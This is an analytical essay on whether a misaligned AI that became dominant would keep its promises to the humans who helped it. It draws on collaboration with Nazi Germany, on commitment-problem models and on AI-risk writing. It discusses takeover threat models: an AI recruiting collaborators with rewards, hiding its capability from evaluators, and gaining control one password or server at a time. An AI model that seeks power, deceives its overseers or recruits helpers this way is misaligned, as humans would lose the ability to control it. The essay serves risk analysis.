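# Whether a dominant misaligned AI would keep promises to its human collaborators

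## The bargain, and why Germany broke similar ones

A misaligned AI is an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. People who study the risks from advanced AI worry that such an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, could become dominant, meaning that no human institution could any longer stop or punish it. It might need human help to get there, since it may lack hands, legal standing or physical access to secure places. In exchange, it could offer people wealth, high office, protection for their families or a territory to govern. Its collaborators are the people who knowingly accept such an offer. The term excludes people whom the AI tricks into helping, because they have made no bargain that it could keep or break.

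The timing makes the bargain risky for the collaborators. They help the AI before its victory, when it needs them, but it can reward them only afterward, because until then it has no territory to hand over and no offices to fill. Meanwhile, they depend on a promise from a party that is about to become far stronger than they are, and they can expect no reward from the side they have betrayed.

No AI has ever been in a position to keep or break such a promise, so the evidence comes from human cases, and unusually many of these come from occupied Europe in the Second World War. By the end of 1941, some 180 million non-Germans lived under German occupation, according to an estimate Hirschfeld cites in *Hitler's War Aims*, and Germany did not have the staff to govern them. Rein (2005), in *Collaboration in Belorussia during the Second World War*, finds that German planners before the war had not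 planned for local helpers at all. The shortage of manpower changed their minds. In Byelorussia, today's Belarus, local personnel came to far outnumber the Germans. Much of the helpers' work was murder, and according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Collaboration*, the Germans depended on local civilians, soldiers and police to annihilate the Jewish population of the territories they occupied, particularly in the east.

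### What the collaborators hoped for

Governments that bargained with Germany were in a different position from fascists who volunteered. Stanley Hoffmann drew this distinction in 1968, and EHNE, a French online encyclopedia of European history, explains it. "State collaboration" is what a government does, willingly or not, to keep order and economic life going under an occupier. The standard example is Vichy France, the regime Marshal Philippe Pétain led after the defeat of 1940. "Collaborationism" is the choice of individuals who agree with the occupier's ideology, such as Vidkun Quisling in Norway or Jacques Doriot in France. The line between the two was not sharp, but the distinction matters for the comparison with an AI because a volunteer who would help anyway has little to bargain with. *Collaboration with the Third Reich*, an essay that follows a typology by the Swiss historian Werner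 Rings, makes this point about what Rings called unconditional collaborators. It puts their support at under two percent of the population on average, and argues that they identified so completely with Nazism that they could not say what, specifically, Germany would owe them after the war. None of them got the power they wanted, and Berlin was little inclined to turn to them as long as the old elites kept order.

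Their hopes varied. Governments wanted a more honourable place in the German-led order, independence, or a revision of the frontiers drawn after 1918. Vichy wanted a peace treaty to replace the armistice and, according to a description of Paxton's *Vichy France*, tried to persuade Hitler to accept France as a partner in his new Europe. Quisling wanted Norway to be an "independent" ally, according to *With fascism on the doorstep*, a history of the Nobel institution in wartime Norway. Anton Mussert, the Dutch Nazi leader, did not want his country to become a German province. In Byelorussia the peasants hoped above all for land reform, and the nationalists for a state. Heinrich Himmler offered the foreigners who fought in the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, a vague racial equality in the Germanic empire that would follow victory. He could hardly offer them sovereignty, since the empire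 was supposed to absorb their countries.

The collaborators got very little of this. Hirschfeld writes that Hitler would not let anyone settle the political shape of postwar Europe in advance, and that the fascist leaders who had demanded a share of power became puppets. Quisling eventually received the title of minister president, but a German commissioner kept the power. In Byelorussia, the Germans proclaimed a "New Agrarian Order" with great pomp in early 1942, mainly to extract the harvest more efficiently. They allowed local administration only up to the level of the *rayon*, or district, and encouraged its officials to spy on and denounce one another so that it would never become a body that could claim to govern. They set up a youth union modelled on the Hitler Youth, then used it to recruit young people for labour in Germany. In the last months of the occupation they permitted a Byelorussian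 Central Council, but obstructed it too.

Not all of this counts as breach, because Germany had never promised many of the things its collaborators hoped for. When Pétain told the French in October 1940 that he was embarking on a path of collaboration, he gave the impression that Hitler had offered it. Hitler had not, and leading Nazis took care to avoid the word. Ziemann (2008), in *The Book of the Week*, a review of Mark Mazower's *Hitler's Empire*, lists an outright refusal to promise subject peoples any political redemption among the distinctive features of Nazi rule. Germany did make some real undertakings. The Norwegian parliament's leaders thought they had an agreement with the Germans in June 1940, and Defense Media Network's *The failure of collaboration* describes an offer by Hitler to the Vichy minister François Darlan to match every French concession with an equal German one.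 But a good part of the record concerns a power that preferred to promise nothing, whereas the AI in question has promised something definite. That is better for its collaborators only if the AI would lose something by breaking the promise.

Germany did reward some of its partners. István Deák, in his New Republic review of *Hitler's Empire*, notes that Germany made concession after concession to Italy and Romania while both seemed reliable allies. When they surrendered to the other side, it shot or enslaved the soldiers it captured. Trades that both sides settled as they went along also held up reasonably well. Sweden, for example, shipped iron ore and received coal for winter heating. The rewards Germany withheld were mostly political ones, promised for later to people who had no way to enforce the promise.

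### Four explanations

Historians have accounted for this record in several ways, and four of them bear on an AI.

- Nothing binds a winner. Political scientists speak of a commitment problem when a bargain fails because a party whose power is growing cannot make its future self keep today's terms. The historian Sørensen, of the University of Oslo, draws a lesson close to this from the agreement of June 1940, which the Germans treated as provisional and then ignored: do not make deals with bullies.
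- Germany's goals left no room for its allies' autonomy. Rein treats the doctrine of a master race as the key to German policy in Byelorussia. Mazower, on Ziemann's reading, stresses the plan to settle the East with Germans, which removed any reason for a lasting accommodation with the people already living there.
- Germany's own offices were rivals. Hans Umbreit wrote of a "lack of administrative unity" in occupied Europe, and Mazower, according to Publishers Weekly's notice of *Hitler's Empire*, shows generals and bureaucrats fighting among themselves for power and spoils.
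- The war pressed Germany to use every resource within reach. Hirschfeld, who draws here on Christian Gerlach, sees a strong causal link between German demands for food and mass starvation in the East.

These explanations are compatible, and Hirschfeld's short paper contains material for all of them, but they lead to different predictions. If the only problem was that nothing bound Germany, its offers should have improved as the war turned against it, because it needed its helpers more and they could withhold more from it or do it more harm. The offers improved late and hardly at all. Rein reports that even on the threshold of defeat any mention of limited Byelorussian independence was anathema to the German authorities. Andrei Vlasov, a captured Soviet general who was willing to raise a Russian army against Stalin, had to wait until December 1944 for Germany to acknowledge his force as an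 independent unit, and by then it yielded no more than 50,000 men. Deák claims that Germany could have won the war had it treated the Russians better and mobilised them. Nobody can check that, but nearly a million Soviet prisoners entered German service even on the terms that Germany did offer, so the help it turned away was probably large. A purely calculating power would have offered more for that help, so something in what Germany wanted, or in how it was organised, prevented it from doing so.

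Racial doctrine does not explain every case either. Bulgarians are Slavs, yet Germany respected Bulgaria's sovereignty enough to let it stay out of the war against the Soviet Union. Slovaks and Croats, also Slavs, served as trusted allies. Deák uses these cases to question whether contempt for Slavs explains as much as most historians think. Unlike the Byelorussian nationalists, Bulgaria had its own government and army, which suggests that leverage explains some of the difference in treatment usually attributed to doctrine.

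### A war that Germany lost

One large limit of the comparison is that Germany never won, so its promises for the time after victory never came due. Every recorded breach happened while Germany was still fighting and needed help, whereas a dominant AI, by definition, would no longer have to fight or need help.

An AI's dominance could make its case look worse or better than Germany's. Germany refused its helpers when it most needed their labour, police and grain, and an AI that didn't need such help would have even less reason to reward them. On the other hand, some of Germany's reasons for exploiting collaborators came from the war. It demanded more weapons, food, workers and soldiers from its partners after June 1941 because it was fighting the Soviet Union, and a secure victor could have relaxed those demands. Hitler also feared what armed helpers might do later. An AI that no human institution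 could stop would have less reason for that fear, and possibly far more resources to spare.

The nearest thing to evidence about the aftermath is a document from when German leaders thought they had almost won. On 16 July 1941, less than a month into the invasion of the Soviet Union, Hitler met senior officials to discuss the future of the East, and his secretary, Martin Bormann, took notes. *Martin Bormann's Minutes of a Meeting at Hitler's Headquarters* (Bormann, 1941) records that Hitler wanted Germany to present itself as a liberator holding a temporary mandate, while secretly preparing the final settlement and knowing that it would never withdraw. He said Germany did not need to declare its aims because "we could do everything wherever we had the power". He also said that only Germans should ever carry arms, even where enlisting subject nations seemed easier at first. The officials were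 also to prepare "with great caution" to annex Finland, which was then fighting on Germany's side. Relations with Romania were good, but Germany should draw its frontiers there on the assumption that they might not stay so.

Himmler was blunter in Oslo, where he told Norwegians that they could hope for no freedom even after a German victory, according to Time's wartime report *Norway the terror begins*.

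All of this suggests that a victorious Germany would have broken its promises, but it is evidence of intention, and the government's intentions were often muddled. Richard Evans, in his London Review of Books review of *Hitler's Empire*, writes that the Germans had no coherent idea of how their empire was to serve its purposes. Deák says only that the Germans may have ended up enslaving and killing the Slavs. The wartime breaches are therefore much firmer evidence than any claim about what Germany would have done after winning, though they took place in a somewhat different situation, while Germany was still fighting.

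### The costs on each side of a promise

None of these historians sets the matter out as a sum, but a sum makes it easier to see where the explanations differ and which of them could carry over to an AI. An AI that weighs its promise only by what serves it will keep the promise when

C ≤ S + P + T + V

where each letter stands for an amount measured by the AI's own goals and weighted by how likely the AI thinks it is. C is the cost of the reward, which is what the AI gives up for its own goal by paying. The right-hand side is what breach would cost it. S is the value of the services that the collaborators would have gone on providing and now will not. P is the penalty that they, or anyone else, can still inflict. T is lost trust: the deals that others will refuse after they have watched the AI default. V is whatever value the AI places on keeping its word, apart from any advantage that this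 brings.

Some invented numbers show how victory changes the result. Suppose the AI would lose 10 by paying the reward. During the struggle, it would lose 17 by defaulting: 8 from the collaborators' future services, 5 from the damage they could do by going to the authorities, and 4 from a reputation for default. It therefore has good reason to pay any instalment that falls due. After the victory, the services are worth 1 and the authorities are gone. If reputation still matters as much as before, the AI would now lose only 5 by defaulting, so it defaults. It would still pay if it lost 5 or less by doing so, or if it placed a value of 5 or more on keeping its word for its own sake. The AI need not have lied at any point. It may have meant the promise when it made it, because it follows the same rule throughout, which is to pay only when defaulting would lose it at least as much.

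The claim that nothing binds a winner is mainly about P, and to a lesser degree about S. Humans could barely penalize a dominant AI, so P would be close to zero unless other AIs imposed a penalty. S may remain even if P is close to zero. Germany's goals clashed with its allies' autonomy, which raised C. A self-governing Byelorussia would have interfered with the German government's plan to give the land to German settlers, while a pension for a Byelorussian official would not have. Pressure to use every resource also raises C, because anything the collaborators might receive could be used for something else. The same pressure shrinks S and T, because a power that may not survive the year cares less about who will work for it in the next.

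The sum describes rivalry among offices less well, because it assumes that the party making a promise also decides whether to keep it. In Byelorussia, a charity called the Popular Self-Aid Organization, whose leaders saw it as the beginnings of a government, was caught between the German civil administration and the security apparatus. Their struggle helped the charity at first but later destroyed it. When one office makes a promise and another can break it, the second does not count the trust and services that the first would lose, so S and T are smaller for the second office than for the state as a whole.

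None of the four explanations involves V. Bormann recorded tactical reasons for discretion, such as not making enemies "prematurely and unnecessarily", and it would be hard to argue that Hitler valued his word beyond its usefulness.

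## Why a winner cannot be held to its promises

The closest wartime case to a bargain with a victor is the armistice France signed with Germany at Compiègne on 22 June 1940. Germany in effect dictated it, according to GHDI, an online collection of sources on German history. Germany had not won the war, but it had beaten France, and from then on it could change the terms far more easily than France could.

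The armistice required France to give up most of its means of resistance before it knew the terms of peace. According to the Armistice Museum's (2018) summary of the clauses, the French had to lay down their arms at once, demobilize their army, disarm their navy, ground their aircraft and hand over the heavy weapons in the unoccupied southern zone. French prisoners of war stayed in Germany. The armistice would remain in force until the two countries signed a peace treaty, whose terms were left for later.

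Pétain and his deputy, Pierre Laval, tried to improve the terms when they met Hitler at Montoire on 24 October 1940. DBNL's *Pétain houdt de boot af*, a Dutch chronicle entry on the meeting, reports that Hitler wanted French troops in Africa and French submarines to fight the British. He said France owed Germany reparations but could share the spoils after Britain's defeat. Pétain said his country was exhausted, asked Hitler to send the prisoners home, and agreed to help only in principle. There were 1.5 million prisoners, according to WW2 Days' *Hitler, Pétain Meet, Pledge Cooperation*, and Pétain also wanted to pay Germany less. He wanted these concessions right away, but he and Laval left with an assurance of concessions if the two sides could later agree on how to collaborate.

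Vichy never got its settlement. Hitler later offered Darlan one German concession for each French one, but this did not lead to a treaty. Large-scale negotiations began when Laval returned as head of government in April 1942, but according to EHNE they concerned French shipments to Germany. In November 1942, after Allied troops landed in French North Africa, German forces occupied the southern zone as well.

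France's inability to bind Germany explains much of this, though probably not all. In 1940 Vichy still had a fleet and an army in Africa that Hitler wanted to use, so it should have been able to get something in return. Italy was one obstacle, because Germany could hardly guarantee France's territory without disappointing its ally. *Sowing the Seeds* (Varley, 2023) recounts how Fascist deputies greeted the new French ambassador in November 1938 with shouts of "Nice, Savoie, Corsica, Tunisia". Germany's later occupation of the south was also a response to a military threat in the Mediterranean, so it is poor evidence that Germany had been waiting for a chance to break the armistice. But the Allied landings in North Africa had taken away much of what Vichy could still offer or withhold, which left little to make Germany respect the boundary it had drawn.

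### The commitment problem

Two political science papers, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), give the standard account of how a change in power can ruin a bargain that both sides want. Both are about war between states, but the reasoning applies to any two parties with something to divide when one is about to become stronger.

In Fearon's model, state A makes a demand in each period, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. A will be stronger from the second period on, and it will then demand as much as it can without provoking B to fight, because no third party can make it ask for less. B can foresee this. The most A can do to prevent an attack now is let B have everything in the first period, and this may not make up for all the worse periods to come. If it doesn't, B attacks while it still has a good chance of winning,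 although both states would have preferred a lasting peaceful division.

Neither state has to be mistaken or malicious. Each knows the other's strength and motives, and the motives never change. B fears the peace it will later have to accept, and need not expect A to attack. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914, which might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Austria and Germany would have no reason to strike first. He thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

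A numerical example illustrates Powell's version of the problem. Suppose that humans and an AI have resources of 1 to divide in each period, and that both apply a discount factor of 0.9, so a payoff in the next period is worth 0.9 times the same payoff now. All present and future resources are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Humans can still try to halt the AI today. They would succeed with a probability of 0.6, but the struggle would destroy a fifth of all present and future resources, so the attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 to them. The AI could expect 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2, and the remaining 2 would be lost in the struggle.

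Because of that waste, both sides could gain by agreeing. If humans received 0.55 of the resources in every period, they would have 5.5 in total and the AI would have 4.5. But suppose that the AI will be dominant from the next period on. It could then take everything, which would be worth 10 to it at that point, whereas keeping the agreement would leave it with 4.5. Humans can work this out in advance. The largest offer that they have reason to believe today is

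1 + 0.9 × (10 − M)

where the 1 is all of today's resources and M is what the AI will be able to secure for itself from the next period on, whatever humans do. When M is 10, the offer is worth 1, no matter how much the AI promises. Humans who can get 4.8 by halting the AI will turn it down, and the AI ends up with an expected 3.2 when it could have had 4.5.

The offer reaches 4.8 only if M is at most about 5.8, which means humans would have to keep a secure hold on roughly 4.2 of the 10 after the AI had grown stronger. A slower rise in the AI's power would also help, since Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides would save by not fighting. But a slow rise only prevents the breakdown, and the weaker side still has to accept worse terms as its strength declines.

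Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this reasoning to AI in a model with two periods. Humans and the AI start with an agreement, which humans can preserve by halting the transition to a more capable AI that needs them less. If they allow the transition, they make a new agreement with the stronger AI. Humans halt when the new agreement would leave them worse off than the old one. Making the later AI more independent or giving it more bargaining power can only strengthen their reason to halt. Some of these halts are wasteful, because a different division in the second period would have left at least one side better off and neither worse off. If the AI could bind itself in the first period, it would offer such a division, and no wasteful halts would remain.

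That last step follows almost directly from what it means to bind oneself. Mohseni's numerical example is more surprising. The AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 between the periods, and Mohseni tries many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. If the AI gives no weight to human welfare, humans halt wastefully in 65 percent of the combinations. If it gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 and its own goal a weight of 0.2, the figure rises to 86 percent, because the AI gives humans such good terms in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappear once the weight on human welfare reaches 0.998.

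The percentages depend on numbers Mohseni chose and on the assumption that extra resources become more valuable to the AI as it grows more capable, so they aren't forecasts. The AI in this example has the same values in both periods, but it is generous while its capability is low and much less generous later, because each unit of resources is then worth far more to its own goal. So collaborators whom an AI treated well before its victory could be wrong to expect the same afterward, even if its values hadn't changed.

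### An AI that nobody can punish

Humans in these models foresee the problem and act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advise people to do the same in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. It promises that if they let it grow into a superintelligence, it will devote a significant fraction of the universe's resources to a future that humans would consider wonderful. They think people should refuse, because nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, and keeping it would mean giving up those resources. In *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a shorter version of the argument, they add that leverage over a weak AI does not limit what it can do once it is strong.

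People usually keep bargains with partners they expect to meet again, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this may not hold for an AI. They cite a familiar result about repeated games. If two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, each does better by cheating in the tenth, because the other can no longer retaliate. Ending the game at random can remove this incentive, because neither player knows which round is the last. In real life, they argue, it is sometimes obvious that the game is over. European powers drove Native American tribes from land that treaties had reserved for them, after the tribes had lost the means to resist. Fearon makes a similar point about two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of retaliation cannot deter either of them, because the one who is shot will not be there to retaliate.

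Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the historical record is mixed. Some European powers mostly kept their treaties, and many rulers generously rewarded foreigners who had supported them. They attribute this to differences in human honour. It could equally be that those rulers still needed to recruit supporters, and so still had a practical reason to keep their promises.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest against the deal they describe, which promises a significant fraction of the universe. In the inequality C ≤ S + P + T + V, that promise makes C enormous, and their argument sets P, the penalty for breach, at zero. Mohseni gives a reason to expect P to shrink even before humans become powerless, which is that the AI judges damage relative to what it can produce. Damage of 5 is a serious loss to an AI that produces 100 but a trivial one to an AI that produces 10,000. Yudkowsky and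 Soares also claim that a superintelligence would not give up even small quantities of resources to keep a promise to humans. The lack of punishment does not establish this on its own, because C may be tiny if the reward is a pension for a few hundred people. The claim then requires S, T and V to be close to zero as well.

### Payment before the victory

A collaborator's simplest protection is to take the reward first, because the AI cannot break a promise it has already carried out. But the AI has little to give before it wins, so it has to promise later payment. In the worked example, it could hand over 1 when humans needed 4.8. Powell (2004) lists limited resources in the present among the conditions that make bargains of this kind fail, along with the inability to commit to later payments and fast changes in power.

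That shortage matters much more for a bargain with humanity than for one with a few accomplices. Humanity would be giving up control of the future, and hardly any advance could compensate for that. A technician with a password gives up far less and may ask for an amount the AI can earn or steal in a week. Impatience also makes the shortage matter less. If the discount factor in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.9, all the resources would be worth 2 and halting the AI would be worth 0.96, so an immediate payment of 1 would be enough. People with heavy debts, a serious illness or a strong preference for the present would be the easiest to recruit with an advance.

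Human collaborators might not be able to ask for much. Mohseni shows that when an AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups, the groups compete by demanding less and less, until the supplier is no better off than it would be without a deal. Only someone with access that no one else can offer, or a group whose members refuse to undercut one another, can demand as much as the help is worth to the AI.

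Paying a collaborator in advance removes the risk that the AI will never pay, but once the AI is dominant, it can take the payment back. It could empty the bank account, seize a house bought with the money or make the currency worthless. A collaborator who had saved the money for a comfortable life under the new regime would be relying on a second promise, that the AI would respect their property.

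Payment in instalments limits how much either side can lose at once. The AI pays for each piece of help as it arrives, and the collaborator stops helping if a payment doesn't come. This works as long as the next piece of help is worth more to the AI than the instalment. For the same reason, Germany's settled trades, such as Swedish ore for German coal, held up better than its political promises. Regular exchange was not always so safe, however. Germany traded with much of Europe through "clearing", a system of negotiated compensation for goods, which EHNE describes as a formidable tool for exploiting the economies of Germany's partners.

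The arrangement is weakest at the step that makes the AI dominant. Suppose a collaborator provides ten pieces of help, each worth 3 to the AI, and the AI pays 1 for each on delivery. After each of the first nine, the AI pays 1 to secure another 3. After the tenth, it needs no more help, so it withholds the last payment and any reward it had put off until after the victory. The collaborator could insist on payment before each step. The AI would then risk the collaborator taking the money and doing nothing, but it could punish that once it is in power. As the AI's power grows, the collaborator's promises therefore become more credible and its own become less so.

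A careful collaborator who planned to stop one step early would have to recognize that step. The AI would probably know before its helpers did that it no longer needed them, and it would have good reason to hide this. Mohseni also models an evaluation after which humans halt any AI they know to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs would lose less by hiding their capability than they could expect to gain by continuing, all of them in the model hide it, including those well disposed to humans.

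Transferring power itself in very small steps does not solve this. Powell describes another model of Fearon's, in which each piece of territory a state gives up makes its rival a little stronger. As long as every step changes the balance only slightly, the two states never fight. Each time, the stronger state asks for just enough to leave the weaker one indifferent between fighting and giving way. The whole series is worth as much to the weaker state as fighting at the outset would have been, but it never reaches a point where refusing is clearly better than accepting. The same could be true of people who hand an AI one more password or server.

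### Hostages

A hostage here means something valuable that one party hands to another and forfeits by breaking its word. In 1940 the stronger side held the hostages. Germany kept the French prisoners to enforce its own terms, as WW2 Days notes. France held nothing comparable. Collaborators of a dominant AI would be in much the same position as the French, since they and their families would live under its rule.

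Before the victory, an AI could give its collaborators hostages of its own, such as control of a switch that cuts the power to its data centres, or the only copy of something it needs. The hostage would have to remain valuable to the AI and out of its reach after it had won. But an AI with factories and laboratories could build other data centres or replace what it had given away, which would make the hostage worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI clever enough to help design a robust safeguard is clever enough to leave itself a way around it.

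If the switch kept working, the people who held it could still stop the AI, and it would not be dominant. Hostages can protect collaborators only by keeping the AI from becoming fully dominant. An AI could reasonably agree to this. Fearon observes that a rising state may want to give away some sources of its new strength because doing so can spare it an attack. He interprets compensation, the old European practice in which a power that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains, as an example. In the worked example, an AI that held M down to 5.8 could credibly promise humans 4.8 and keep 5.2 for itself, which is better than the 3.2 it could expect from a struggle.

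But the AI has this incentive only when the people who could halt it know enough to threaten it. An AI that wins over a few collaborators in secret is trying to keep those people from learning that much. The collaborators could threaten to expose it, but it would give them hostages only if the threat was serious enough and it had no easier way to keep them quiet.

### Guarantors and courts

Fearon's gunslingers could live in peace if there were a sheriff. For a collaborator, the sheriff would be a guarantor, a third party that punishes whichever side breaks the bargain. Vichy had no guarantor. For a time it hoped that Italy could help it against Germany. Varley traces this hope to French policy before the war, when officials believed that Mussolini moderated Hitler. She calls it a delusion that France could gain much by dividing the two. Mussolini had ambitions at France's expense, and he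 preferred a powerful ally to a defeated neighbour.

To guarantee a bargain with an AI, a third party would need the power to hurt the AI after it won and a reason to do so on the collaborators' behalf. A foreign government with nuclear weapons might meet both conditions while the AI was still gaining power, but by definition no human institution could once the AI was dominant. That leaves other AIs, and whether they would punish one another is a separate question. Mohseni points out that relying on another AI only moves the problem, because the bargain then depends on how much that AI cares about humans. The alternative is a constraint inside the dominant AI, which is a form of alignment.

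Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences might be able to create their own guarantor by jointly supervising the construction of a third AI that both trusted, then gradually giving it power until it could carry out the deal. Humans could not safely join such an arrangement unless they could read an AI's mind well enough to tell what the third AI would do.

Courts are weaker guarantors, because they depend on others to enforce their judgments. No court today would uphold a contract to help an AI seize power. The collaborators might not even be able to prove what the AI had promised them. Laval and Mussolini discussed Abyssinia privately in January 1935 and kept no written record. Varley recounts that Mussolini came away convinced that France had given him a free hand there, while Laval maintained that he had promised no such thing. Each government could at least tell its side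 publicly. A collaborator who complained in public before the AI won would be confessing to a crime, and one who complained afterward would be addressing a public that the AI controlled.

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that humans and AIs can profit from repeated trade. According to Mohseni, their argument excludes the most capable AIs, because such AIs might need nothing from humans. Mohseni adds that such rights support trade only as long as further trade is worth more to the AI than defaulting. A dominant AI might keep courts open to settle disputes among its human subjects, but it would obey a judgment against itself only if obeying suited it.

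### What a collaborator could keep

The safest rewards are those the collaborator has already used up. A dominant AI could take back a fortune, but not the ten years the collaborator had lived comfortably on it, or the care it had bought for a parent who has since died. If the AI had ruined the career of the collaborator's enemy as a favour, it could not restore that career. If the collaborator had asked for a scientific result to be published, people would have had the use of it even if the AI later suppressed it. A cure for a disease is less secure because the AI could still kill the patient, even though it could not undo the treatment.

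High office and a territory to govern last only as long as the AI respects them. In the eighteenth century the East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become the province's ruler, or Nawab. He did become Nawab, so the Company kept its promise in a narrow sense, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the Company soon effectively ruled Bengal. Protection for a family is even harder to secure, because the AI would have to provide it every day and the collaborator cannot collect it in advance.

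A collaborator might keep ordinary possessions, such as a house and a garden, simply because the AI had no use for them. Mohseni accepts that humans lose nothing if an AI can get all it wants without taking what they have, but doubts that this would ever be true of an AI whose goal is always served by more resources. Such an AI could outbid people for land, energy and materials without needing to attack anyone.

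## What the helpers are worth after victory, and what their reward costs

A collaborator's house and garden are safe only while the stronger side has no use for them. Germany wanted much of what occupied France produced, so it charged France far more for the occupation than the occupation cost. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts the payments at 19.5 percent of French GDP in 1940, 36.8 percent in 1941, 36.9 percent in 1942, 55.5 percent in 1943 and 27.9 percent in 1944. These shares are rough. Germany held France for only part of 1940 and 1944. Official GDP also leaves out a large black market, so the true shares were somewhat lower.

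The daily charge changed with the course of the war. Germany first demanded 400 million francs a day, more than it could spend while fighting short campaigns, and the surplus piled up at the Banque de France. In May 1941, after French protests and an offer of shares in Polish and Balkan companies, Germany lowered the charge to 300 million. When the invasion of the Soviet Union failed to bring a quick victory, Hitler had to mobilise the whole economy. Germany spent the surplus and in December 1942 raised the charge to 500 million.

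Germany treated French labour in much the same way. Until 1942 it relied mainly on the prisoners of war it already held. That April Fritz Sauckel, Hitler's head of labour recruitment, set out to bring another 150,000 skilled French workers to Germany. Laval tried to get something in return with the *relève*, or relief, an exchange of one prisoner for every three workers, and Hitler agreed to release 50,000 prisoners on those terms. This did not satisfy Germany for long, and by September Vichy had decreed compulsory labour. In February 1943, under further German pressure, it made all men born from 1920 to 1922 liable for two years' service. That autumn about 1.4 million French workers, including prisoners, were in Germany, which reduced France's labour force by about a tenth.

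The pressure of war explains the labour draft and the rise in Germany's demands from about 37 percent to 55 percent of French output better than it explains why those demands were so high to begin with. Germany was already taking more than a third of French output in 1941, before it had accepted total mobilisation, and for part of that time it was collecting money it could not spend. If it had taken only what the emergency required, it would have asked for less.

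Even at the height of the draft, Germany left some workers in France because they were more useful there. Albert Speer, the munitions minister, wanted French factories to produce more, which they could not do while Sauckel was removing their staff. Occhino and colleagues describe how Speer designated certain plants whose workers were exempt from the draft. Germany had promised these workers nothing, and they had no special claim on it.

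### Denmark

Denmark did much better than France. According to EHRI's *Danish Reports*, it kept control of its government, police, courts and armed forces until August 1943, and it dealt with Germany through the German Foreign Office.

Denmark also supplied Germany with food. *The Wages of Collaboration*, a study of these deliveries, finds that in 1943–1945 Denmark provided 14 percent of the meat and pork eaten in Germany's big cities, more than 20 percent of what the armed forces ate, and as much as a third of the armed forces' butter. According to the study, the deliveries won Denmark some political freedom. German officials in Copenhagen and Berlin repeatedly warned that a change of regime would put the food at risk, and Germany paid generous enough prices to keep farmers producing. The historian Lund told Times Higher Education that this was a much more efficient way to use another country's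 economy than the confiscations Germany practised elsewhere.

But usefulness alone did not earn a country good treatment. France supplied 42 percent of everything Germany extracted from occupied countries, according to an estimate by Alan Milward that Occhino and colleagues cite, yet Germany still exploited it harshly. How much output Germany would have lost by being harsher may have mattered more. A farmer who expects soldiers to take his pigs can stop breeding them, but a prisoner working under guard in a German factory has less power to cut output.

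Germany had other reasons for restraint. Giltner's history of German-Danish economic cooperation, *In the friendliest manner*, stresses how readily the Danish government kept public order and a stable economy, which saved Germany the trouble. The Nazis' view of Danes as a Germanic people probably helped too, but it can't have been enough, because they viewed Norwegians the same way and still put a German commissioner over Norway.

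In August 1943, when the Danish government could no longer control strikes and sabotage, Germany demanded martial law and the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused, and the German army took over. Food deliveries to Germany still peaked between 1943 and 1945, and Giltner finds that Germany's economic restraint continued. Germany could manage without the Danish cabinet but still needed the farmers. So the officials who had warned against a change of regime were too pessimistic, at least about a change that left most of the civil service in place.

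### An emergency and an open-ended goal

A dominant AI would have no war to win, but it might still want every resource it could get. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives the usual reason, which AI risk researchers call instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI ultimately wants, it is likely to want resources too, because they help with almost any goal. An AI whose task is to clean a factory will do it better with more supplies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. An AI that wanted to prove theorems could use the same metal and energy to build computers.

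Such an AI has an insatiable goal, so more resources are always useful to it. Like wartime Germany, it would have a use for whatever its helpers owned, but its need would be less urgent. Germany needed shells in 1943 and could not wait until 1950 for them. An AI with no enemy can wait, so it has reason to care about what people might produce for it in ten years. Small amounts would also matter less to it. One more division at the right moment may decide a battle, but a thousandth more metal lets an AI make only roughly a thousandth more paperclips.

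On the other hand, an insatiable goal outlasts any emergency. Germany eased its demands slightly in 1941, when it had more francs than it could use, but an AI with an insatiable goal would always have a use for another franc or acre. In the inequality C ≤ S + P + T + V, war raises C, the cost of the reward, and reduces S and T, the value of future services and trust. An insatiable goal does not reduce S or T for a patient AI, but it keeps C above zero permanently.

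### Taxing people instead of robbing them

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, thinks that greed could make an AI restrain itself. One of his models has a single AI that cares nothing for people, has no rivals and cannot be punished or escaped. It wants zinc, which people mine. Each period it can buy the zinc, tax the miners or seize everything they have. Seizure brings in the most at first, but it leaves people with little reason to go on mining, so the AI gets only a small remainder in later periods. A tax brings in less at first and leaves the miners enough to make mining worthwhile. The AI does at least as well by taxing when

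d × (seizure − remainder) ≥ seizure − tax

where d is its discount factor, "seizure" is its gain in the period when it takes everything, "remainder" is what it gets in each period after that, and "tax" is what it would get in every period by taxing instead.

Suppose the AI can either collect a tax of 4 every period or seize everything, which brings in 10 now and leaves a remainder that yields 1 in each later period. If it seizes, it gets 6 more now but 3 less in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later losses are worth 27 today, so the AI taxes, but at 0.5 they are worth only 3, so it seizes. The two options are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.67.

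Thompson expects a real AI to be on the patient side of that line, because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up by its operators or by itself. He also warns that developers who try to prevent power-seeking by designing AIs to care only about the near future could make a powerful AI more inclined to rob people.

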